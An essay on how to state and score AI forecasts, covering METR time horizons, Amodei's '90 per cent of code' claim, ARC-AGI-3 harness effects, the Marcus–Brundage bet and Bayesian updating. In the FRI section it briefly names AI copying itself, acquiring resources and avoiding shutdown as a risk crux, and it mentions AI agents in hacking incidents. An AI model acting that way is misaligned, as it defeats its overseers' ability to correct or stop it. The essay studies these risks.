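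So far this is not much of a slowdown. METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace was for October, after Amodei's call, and by late November OpenAI had released new versions of its models. A pause of a few weeks at one company might excuse a forecast for being a few weeks late, but not for being two years late. The AI Futures forecasters would make their claim easier to judge by naming a threshold now, such as an agreement that stops the leading companies from training more capable models for at least three months.

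Forecasters could also publish a probability without the condition. Suppose a forecaster thinks a system has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 10 per cent chance with one, and thinks a slowdown is 30 per cent likely. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10, or 45 per cent. Anyone can check that figure against what happens, whether or not there is a slowdown, and publishing it also commits her to a view on how likely a slowdown is.

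Anthropic attached no such condition to its forecast for 2027. In its formal submission, the forecast begins with "Based on current research trajectories", but this phrase reads more naturally as a reason for the forecast than as a condition. If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, Amodei's call for a slowdown will not void the forecast.

The AI Futures forecasters also want a pause, so they hope their own forecast will never be tested. In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton described how a public prediction can change the course of events and so prevent its own fulfilment. His example was Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated while most people grew poorer. Socialist campaigning helped spread labour unions, which slowed the process Marx had predicted. In 1948 Merton described the reverse case, in which a sound bank fails because its depositors hear that it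 is failing and rush to withdraw their money. AI forecasts could have either effect. A government that believes powerful AI is a year away may restrict its development, and an investor who believes it may fund another data centre.

If people heed a forecaster's warning and her predicted date then passes without the capability arriving, she may still have been right. She would need to show that development was on course for that date until people acted, and that the measures they took were large enough to cause the delay. Measurements from before the slowdown would help her a good deal.

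### Nobody can measure the result

Forecasts about how long a task AI can do usually use METR's time horizon. METR finds out how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, then records how often a model succeeds at them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original study combined three sets of tasks. One contained 66 tasks that take between 1 and 30 seconds, and another had problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours. This range let METR put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as much later models.

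METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which it crosses 50 per cent, called the 50 per cent time horizon. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is that time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the AI model succeeds on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its time horizon is four hours at 50 per cent success but one hour at 80 per cent, so a forecast that doesn't give the success rate is incomplete.

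METR can find the crossing point only if the model fails some tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that after Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, METR's best estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. When a model fails few tasks, a few results on long tasks can change the estimate a lot. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and used estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

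This ceiling affected only some forecasts. A model clearly above 16 hours confirms a forecast of 10 hours and refutes the claim that no model will reach 10. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again* discusses an earlier forecast with a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40. METR could not have reliably distinguished 20 hours from 40 with the old tasks.

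In November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the best models can now do a 40-hour week's work, the forecast of 24 hours was too low, and the result is near the top of the forecaster's stated range. But the forecast was about the old suite, and METR had already found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are included. The forecaster would therefore have to accept the new suite as a fair replacement before the result could test the forecast.

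Longer tasks don't help test forecasts about judgement. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that developers have used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, to make large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or slow to appear. Evaluators have much the same problem, because testing whether an AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" would require expert judges, who might disagree.

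A forecaster can also choose a measure that works but measures the wrong thing. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's original tasks lacked much of what makes real work difficult. A computer scored them all, none involved working with other agents, and mistakes had consequences in only a few. He concludes that one can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. This is too harsh if it means the results are no evidence at all, and it doesn't count against a forecast about METR's own measure. But it is a good reason not to treat a long time horizon as proof that AI can do somebody's job.

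METR has tried another approach that is less likely to run out of hard questions, because a model can always try to improve its result further. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors needed roughly 16 hours to make the training 1 per cent faster, which at $150 an hour comes to about $2,500. The expenditure horizons of six AI models ranged from zero to $3,300. However, one contest is a narrow basis for a forecast about research in general.

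Sometimes the measurements exist but outsiders can't see them. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. The public is therefore less able than METR to test forecasts about the pace of work inside Anthropic.

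### Rivals expect the same events

People who disagree completely about what will happen by the end of the century can still agree almost entirely about the next five years. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict events, looked for ways round this problem with 22 people who disagreed about the danger of AI. The study, published in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, was one in which opponents work together to study their own dispute. The "concerned" group, all of them experts in the field, gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, who were mainly people with excellent forecasting records, gave 0.12 per cent.

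The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about the risk by 2100. For each one, they forecast the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes and if it was no. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that a leading crux would be expected to narrow the twenty-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point.

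Suppose, for example, that both groups think an event by 2030 has a 60 per cent chance if AI is on course for catastrophe and a 50 per cent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.2. If the event happens, somebody who started with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe should move to about 23 per cent, and somebody who started at 0.12 per cent should move to about 0.14 per cent. They would be no closer to agreement.

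The groups did not persuade each other by argument either. Dylan Matthews, in an article excerpted on the blog Ethical Psychology, took this as a sign that their disagreement did not come from a lack of information or exposure to other views, since the study had given them a great deal of both. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a later version as Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about the "limits of adversarial collaboration". Those limits may apply less widely than the subtitle suggests, because the twenty-two participants were chosen for their disagreement and are not a representative sample of people who disagree, and because in 2023 they were choosing questions about systems that nobody had built.

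The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights this result, which suggests that much of the dispute is about how soon serious harm might come. Evidence on that question may arrive earlier. For example, forecasters could ask how quickly AI will start to automate research, which METR is now trying to measure.

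### The charge that doom is unfalsifiable

Critics of the most pessimistic forecasts say the problem goes beyond a shortage of near-term tests. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Three founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs with AI, responded in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complain that the book contains less evidence than its title would lead a reader to expect. They also argue that the misbehaviour of present models looks like ordinary human failings, and that developers have made successive models safer by finding and fixing faults.

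A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum responded to the essay by Barnett and colleagues that it is a mistake to accept only empirical evidence. This is partly right, since engineers can have good theoretical reasons to think that a bridge will collapse before anyone drives over it. But the harder an argument is to test, the more its conclusion depends on every step being right, which makes very high confidence difficult to justify.

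Other defenders say that the pessimists have made plenty of testable predictions, but that these critics share them. The pessimists predicted capable systems that pursue goals, while other people thought that machines would never match human intelligence or would remain passive tools. Critics who also expect such systems, but think they will be safe, make the same predictions for the years before superintelligence, so their view is no easier to refute in those years than the pessimists' view.

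The defenders are right that the two sides are in the same position, but some theories are still harder to falsify than others. If a pessimist treats an AI's bad behaviour as a warning and its good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding its aims, nothing today's models do could refute the pessimist's claim about them.

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional forecast. A superintelligence that left people alive would refute it, but the question is still open because nobody has built one. If the forecast is true, nobody would survive to confirm it, which is a good reason not to test it by experiment. The claim that developers can keep finding and fixing faults all the way to superintelligence is also open because no superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky and Soares think there will be only one chance to get a superintelligence right, so fixing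 faults in weaker models doesn't refute their view.

Both sides could still make more predictions about existing models. In 2026, AI agents were involved in several serious hacking incidents. A pessimist can call these early signs of the danger, and a critic can call them the kind of fault developers know how to fix. The incidents would be better evidence if both sides had predicted how likely they were and how often they would recur after developers tried to stop them.

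## Settling what was predicted

When a forecast's date arrives, the forecaster and her critics often discover that they had read it differently. "AI will soon write most software" could refer to one company or the whole world, and to lines of code or finished programs. They can't agree on a verdict until they agree on which she meant. To operationalize a claim is to replace it with one that names an observable result and a date, as Greenblatt did with Anthropic's "powerful AI". Ideally, the forecaster does this in advance, because critics and supporters who do it afterwards already know which reading would favor their side.

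If it is too late for that, it is fairest to start from the exact words, work out what a reasonable listener could have taken them to mean, and judge the forecast under each reading. Sometimes the verdict is the same under every plausible reading, so there is no need to choose between them.

### Ninety per cent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei spoke about AI and jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", which put the deadline at 10 September. In twelve months, he said, we "may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all of the code".

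Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported that the forecast covered "all the code produced", which is a natural reading in a talk about jobs across the economy. The Information checked this version after six months by asking Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave the forecast an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 per cent of all code, and 20 to 25 per cent of the code that went into production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence for an exact figure, but the true share would have to be more than double Claude's estimate for the forecast to be right. AI Forecast Ledger, a website that scores public predictions, also lists the forecast as missed (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

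In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Greenblatt charitably interprets Amodei as having meant code at Anthropic. This may not be the most charitable interpretation, because AI may write a larger share of the code at firms that do simpler work. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, told The Information he wouldn't be surprised if AI wrote or first drafted 90 per cent of front-end code, the code for the part of a website or app that users see.

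It also matters which lines count. Greenblatt counts code that employees merge into a code base that colleagues use or that the company may deploy. He leaves out code that models produce during their own training and probably also scripts that somebody runs once and throws away. Relying partly on private conversations with Anthropic's staff, he put the company-wide average by this count at about 50 per cent in October 2025. For all code that was of any use, including throwaway scripts, he thought the share was probably closer to 90 per cent than to 50, but hard to measure.

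Amodei defended the forecast. In September he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Greenblatt believed those teams were a minority.

| Reading | Evidence from autumn 2025 | Verdict |
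|---|---|---|
| All code in the world | Roughly 40 per cent, by Claude's estimate | Refuted |
| All code merged at Anthropic | About 50 per cent, by Greenblatt's estimate | Refuted |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Probably nearer 90 per cent than 50, with no good measurement | Unresolvable |
| Code merged by some teams at Anthropic | About 90 per cent | Met |

Amodei probably didn't mean the last reading, which is too weak, since people don't say "the code" to mean the code of a few teams. Few people would count throwaway scripts as part of "the code" either. The forecast was false on the two ordinary readings.

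Later figures from Anthropic are higher. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all of his code for more than two months. But he is one engineer, and an unusually keen user of the tool he runs. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) put Claude's share of merged code in May at over 80 per cent. Anthropic would probably have said so if the share had reached 90, which suggests that it was still short of the mark eight months after the deadline. Amodei predicted the right direction but set the date too early, as Simon did when he predicted a computer chess champion. Greenblatt had expected the milestone to take 9 to 15 months from March 2025, so he may have been slightly too optimistic as well.

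The twelve-month forecast is harder to fault because Amodei said "may", which commits him to very little. Greenblatt points out that people often misquote it as a firm expectation. If Amodei had said "will", even the figure at Anthropic for May 2026 would be evidence against the forecast.

Some critics also judged Amodei's forecast by the wrong test. He complained that people thought it had failed because Anthropic hadn't fired 90 per cent of its engineers. He was right to object, because he had said in March that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure.

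### Blaming the test

Even when everyone agrees on the wording, a failed test can have more than one explanation. Simon's missed date, for example, could reflect an error in his theory or in the rate of progress he assumed. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued more generally in 1906 that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with other assumptions, such as that the instruments work. In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all our beliefs, claiming that we can keep any statement if we give up enough others. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

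A forecast, like a theory, can escape refutation because testing it relies on auxiliary assumptions about the measure, the sample and the test setup. A defender of Amodei could say that lines of code were the wrong measure, or that Anthropic's average included unusual teams. Critics can likewise dismiss a success by saying that the model had seen the questions before.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. A model has to work out each game's rules and goal by playing it, and its score depends on how efficiently it plays compared with people, who can solve all the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it can remember. The official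 harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. It also began dropping the oldest parts of the game record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

OpenAI changed both settings and ran the public games again, and the score rose from 13.3 per cent to 38.3. This makes the explanation much better than an ordinary excuse, because it implied that a better memory would raise the score, and OpenAI tested this. If the model had just been bad at puzzles, the change should have made little difference. But the harness doesn't explain the whole gap between the model and people. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same games.

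ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses and published both scores on the model's launch day in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets them carry forward notes of their choice. The Provider Adapter keeps a model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning effort, since Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its effort was set to "none".

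Suppose someone had forecast in June 2026 that an AI would score "above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year". That forecast has three possible readings.

- If the forecaster meant the Standard harness, the forecast is still open, because Astra fell 27 points short and the year isn't over.
- If she meant that some AI system would be able to play the games that well, Astra has met the forecast. ARC Prize ran the test itself, on games it keeps out of the public set, and any developer can use the features that the adapter relies on.
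- If she made a bet and the terms named no harness, the Standard score is the fairer one to use, because that was the official setup when both sides agreed to the bet.

Sceptics should be held to the same standard. The forecast "No AI system will pass 90 per cent before 2027" is false, and a sceptic can't defend it by appealing to the Standard harness unless he named that harness beforehand.

Comparisons between models also need to account for the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's score of 99.9 per cent circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, including in TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol.

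Forecasters should also specify whose figures count. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, posted the Standard score as 66 per cent. OpenAI's launch page listed the higher score as 99.99 per cent, after an embargoed draft had listed it as 98.6. A forecast of "above 99.95" would have been correct according to OpenAI's page but wrong according to ARC Prize's table.

### A question that outlived its tests

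Metaculus is a website where people forecast the answers to questions with written resolution criteria. One of its best-known questions comes from Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. To settle it, a single, unified AI system must be able to do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell a program from a person in a written conversation.
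- Score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun refers to. In "the ladder didn't fit in the van because it was too long", for example, "it" is the ladder.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of an SAT, the American college entrance exam, from about 2015 to 2020, working from images of the pages. In 2016 that meant a score of 600.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

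Some of these are no longer good tests. The Loebner competition has stopped, so no system can win its prize. Companies train their chatbots to say they are AI, so a developer would have to prepare a model specially to pass as a person. Winograd schemas and old SAT papers are all over the internet, so a model may have seen the answers in training. *Montezuma's Revenge* was a good challenge when researchers trained programs to play Atari games from scratch, but a modern model may have read a guide to all 24 rooms.

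The Turing test is probably still the hardest of the four because, as *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) points out, it is the only one with an opponent. An examiner who knows what language models get wrong can ask about that, whereas the questions on an SAT paper are fixed in advance.

Some current system may already be able to do all four. But the question is when such a system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced", so ability alone isn't enough, and no company has much to gain from running a set of tests from 2020. Under that wording the question remains open, and AI Forecast Ledger still listed it as pending in September 2026. Someone who forecast 2025 was therefore wrong, though AI may have reached the required ability close to that date.

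The forecasts have moved later even as the models have improved. The median on Metaculus was 19 April 2027 in August 2025, 17 October 2027 by the end of that October, and 23 August 2028 in the site's list of questions in July 2026. The passage of time could explain most of this shift, without forecasters having become much more pessimistic. In August 2025 they had put a quarter of their probability before 9 January 2026. Once that date passed without a result, the new median was the date by which they had originally expected a 62.5 per cent chance of success (the lost 25, plus half of the other 75). They had given 50 per cent by April 2027 and 75 per cent by June 2030, so that date fell around late 2028, or a little earlier if they thought the nearer years more likely. Forecasters who hadn't changed their minds would therefore have ended up close to the July figure.

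The forecast date depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on anyone's view of AI. On the same day in October 2025, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in 2027, but their median forecast on a separate question about the first "general AI system" was June 2033.

### Marcus's two wagers

Gary Marcus has twice written down what would prove him wrong. In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus responded in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, where he offered to bet Musk $100,000 and named five things he said AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of them. Other people added to the stake, and within days Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) reported in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that it had reached $500,000, but Musk didn't reply.

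In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed to bet against Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The two left out physical tasks so that the result wouldn't depend on progress in robotics.

| Task | Musk offer (2022) | Brundage bet (2024) |
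|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its characters, conflicts and motives | Yes | Yes |
| Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Yes | Yes |
| Cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes | No |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description | Yes | Yes |
| Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check | Yes | Yes |
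| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | No | Yes |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours | No | Yes |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | No | Yes |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | No | Yes |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | Yes |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | No | Yes |

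Nobody owes money under the 2022 offer because Musk did not accept it, but Marcus's five forecasts can still be judged true or false in 2029. In June 2024, Marcus added that one system would have to do all three tasks. This is a fair reading of "general", and he labelled it as a later clarification, but it makes his side easier to defend. A judge should record the result both with and without it.

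Which side forecasters favour in a bet can depend heavily on the threshold. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. The same page showed a 96 per cent chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements before 2030, which is roughly what Musk would have needed to win.

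A panel of judges that both men must agree on will decide the bet with Brundage. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They must assess whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if no company has attempted it. This avoids a problem with the Metaculus question, which stays unresolved until somebody runs the tests, even if a capable system already exists. But the judges may have to estimate what a system could do if someone tried.

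The judges will rule only after the deadline, so any task that AI seems to have managed is so far only a claim. The strongest claim is for video games. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed* and won a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training cutoff. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. A sceptical judge could object that ARC's games are small and that two commercial games aren't "almost any".

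The case for Nobel-calibre discoveries is less clear. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis might qualify if it holds up, but the bet requires "little or no human involvement", and Levent Alpoge also worked on the proof. The judges would also have to decide whether mathematics counts as science.

Other tasks look further away. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, wrote in September that machines still make things up and that the smartest people can write Pulitzer-worthy novels. Invented facts would disqualify the biographies and legal briefs. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Astra's hallucination rate on its knowledge benchmark at 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for the previous model. The rate is still high, though a system that can look up its sources should do better.

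Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI must do all eight of the others, including the Nobel-calibre discovery. Marcus could therefore win even if AI does seven of the ten.

The odds show less about Brundage's confidence than they would in an ordinary bet. Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he would ordinarily need about a 91 per cent chance of winning to break even on average. But both men have promised to give the same amount to charity whoever wins, so the result affects only who chooses the charities. Marcus and Brundage also warn readers not to infer Marcus's view from the odds at all.

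They also narrowed one of the tasks after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about asking AI to translate arbitrary proofs. The task now covers only proofs that rest on material already in formal libraries, or close to it. The AI must succeed on all 20 papers. This is strict, since a system that gets 95 per cent of such papers right has only a 36 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.95²⁰). At 99 per cent, the chance is 82 per cent. This gives "reliably" a fairly definite meaning for proofs, but the word is still undefined for code and novels.

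### Writing the terms

Good resolution criteria specify which systems or people the forecast covers, what counts as success, how the test will run, and when it ends. They also specify where the figures come from and who will rule on doubtful cases. As the Metaculus question shows, they should also cover what happens if the test disappears or nobody runs it. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's Greg Brockman gave no definition or test when they said in September that AGI had arrived.

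Amodei could have made his forecast in this form:

> By 10 September 2025, AI will have written at least 90 per cent of the lines that Anthropic's employees merged in the previous month, excluding synthetic training data. Anthropic will publish the figure and its method in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. If it doesn't, an outside auditor will decide.

This would have taken him about a minute longer to say, and it would have saved a lot of argument.

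But a forecast this precise may no longer be about what people care about, which is whether AI is taking over the work of programming. The share of lines is only a proxy for that. Suppose an engineer spends 30 per cent of her time writing code and the rest on design, review and meetings. If AI does 90 per cent of the writing and takes none of her time, she saves 27 per cent of her week. She can then do the same work in 73 per cent of the time, which makes her about 1.4 times as fast. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's staff reported a similar gain in 2025, saying Claude made them 20 to 40 per cent faster even though it probably wrote most of the code they committed.

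Greenblatt guessed that even a 90 per cent share would make engineers less than twice as fast, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. A reader of Redwood Research objected that good engineers check what they merge, and would have been surprised by a gain of less than four times. By the arithmetic above, a fourfold gain would require engineers to spend about 83 per cent of their time writing code, which few do. The reader could still be right if AI also speeds up design and review.

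ARC-AGI-3 has the same weakness. Its designers expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it learned to solve the games, and Astra proved them wrong. But they had said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks. A forecast of "above 90 per cent" can therefore come true without settling whether AI can handle a week of ordinary office work.

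Marcus and Brundage dealt with this problem by giving their judges discretion. "Pulitzer-calibre" is vague, but a panel can reject a book that meets every formal requirement but is dull. However, the two men can't be sure how the panel will rule, and the loser may feel cheated. For most forecasts it is better to use a precise measure and publish a second forecast about what the measure is supposed to show. Amodei could have added how much faster he expected Anthropic's engineers to be once AI wrote 90 per cent of their code. Then, if the code forecast had come true and the engineers had sped up by only a third, readers could have seen which of his beliefs was wrong.

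## What one missed forecast shows when it was a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that some AI system will do X by 2030, and none does. Her forecast implied a 30 per cent chance of this, so the result doesn't contradict her. An outcome can strictly refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 per cent, because only those rule anything out. But a miss should still lower our confidence in a forecaster, more so if she said 95 per cent than if she said 55, and we can use probability theory to calculate by how much.

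### Bayes's rule

The rule takes its name from Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman of the eighteenth century. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probabilities of two rival views:

> odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result if one view is right, divided by its probability if the other view is right. For views A and B and a result E, it is P(E | A) / P(E | B). A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither view. Readers who start with different odds should still multiply them by the same ratio, so they can agree about what a result shows while disagreeing about which view is more likely to be right.

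### Anthropic's 50 per cent and Greenblatt's 6

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gave about a 6 per cent chance that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027, and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50 per cent. A reader who finds the two views equally credible would give them odds of 1 to 1.

If powerful AI has not arrived by the deadline, that result had a 50 per cent chance on Anthropic's view and a 94 per cent chance on Greenblatt's. The likelihood ratio is 0.50/0.94, or about 0.53. A reader who started with even odds between the two views would now have odds of 0.53 to 1 for Anthropic's, which is a probability of 0.53/1.53, or about 35 per cent.

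If powerful AI arrives, the ratio is 0.50/0.06, or about 8 to 1 in Anthropic's favour, and the probability that its view is right rises to 89 per cent.

The question therefore tests the two parties very unequally. Somebody who says 50 per cent can't be very surprised by either answer. Greenblatt put nearly all his probability on one answer, so he gains little if he is right and loses a lot if he is wrong. At these probabilities, one success would count as heavily for Anthropic as between three and four independent misses would count against it.

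This is fair to Greenblatt because the larger change in our reader's confidence is also proportionally less likely. She should give powerful AI a 28 per cent chance, halfway between 50 and 6. She therefore has a 28 per cent chance of raising her confidence in Anthropic's view by 39 points and a 72 per cent chance of lowering it by 15. Multiplying each change by its probability gives about 11 points, so the expected rise and fall cancel. If they didn't, she could predict which way her confidence would move on average, and should adjust it now.

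Greenblatt rightly concludes that nobody should change their mind very much because of this one miss, though Anthropic should admit it and adjust its views. A miss also would not show that his figure of 6 per cent was right. It would slightly favour a forecast of 1 per cent over his, by a ratio of 0.99 to 0.94.

### Evidence before the deadline

Evidence can count against a forecast well before its deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50 per cent chance of happening within five years, with 10 percentage points on each year, and her rival gives it 5 per cent, with 1 point on each year. Her forecast implies a 70 per cent chance that the first three years will pass without the event, and his implies 97 per cent. If they do pass without it, the ratio of those two probabilities is 0.72, so a reader who began with even odds between the forecasts should now give hers 42 per cent.

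| Years without the event | Chance of this on her view | Chance of this on his view | Probability of her view, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| 2 | 80% | 98% | 45% |
| 3 | 70% | 97% | 42% |
| 4 | 60% | 96% | 38% |
| 5 | 50% | 95% | 34% |

She should also lower her own forecast. Of the 70 percentage points of probability she has left, only 20 fall before the deadline, so her forecast should drop from 50 per cent to 29 per cent. She should still say 50 per cent after three years only if she has learned something that makes the event more likely.

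This depends on how she spread her probability across the years. If she had put 1 point on each of the first three years and 47 on the last two, three years without the predicted event would be exactly as probable on her view as on her rival's, so they would not be evidence for either view over the other. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development may well think that most of the chance comes late. She should say so at the start, since otherwise she can move the probability to later years each time an early one passes.

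Anthropic didn't say how it spread its probability over time. Greenblatt reasoned that a company giving at least 50 per cent by early 2027 would presumably put more than 25 per cent on powerful AI arriving before October 2026. It had not arrived by then. If we assume Anthropic put 25 per cent on the period before October and 25 per cent on the months from then to early 2027, ruling out the first period leaves 25 points out of 75. Its probability of powerful AI by early 2027 should therefore have fallen to about a third, other things being equal.

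METR found that work at Anthropic had sped up a great deal, so other things weren't equal. Greenblatt had decided beforehand that if AI reached the June 2026 milestones in the timeline he derived, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6 per cent to perhaps 15. That multiplies the odds by about 2.8, so he was treating the milestones as about 2.8 times as likely if powerful AI was going to arrive by early 2027 as if it wasn't. This ratio is fairly small for such rapid progress, perhaps because he thought that powerful AI so soon would probably need a breakthrough, which might come after June. AI seems to have reached the milestone for speed but not the one for the length of tasks, so even this update isn't fully justified.

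### The Olympiad gold medal

Opponents seldom each give a probability for the same event. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress than Yudkowsky, came close in November 2021. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six hard problems. Christiano recorded their positions in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 per cent chance of gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which by his definition was usually the sixth.

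In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a score of 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), both companies' models solved the first five problems but not the sixth. The president of the IMO confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs.

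The likelihood ratio is 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, so a reader who started at even odds would now give his view 67 per cent. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or 1.1 to 1 in Christiano's favour, and the same reader would have given Christiano's view 52 per cent. Christiano had worked this out beforehand in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds. Yudkowsky would get one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano would get an eighth of a bit if none did. Christiano was uneasy about this and would have liked Yudkowsky to be the one making a surprising prediction. They looked for a claim that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely but found none that would be settled in time.

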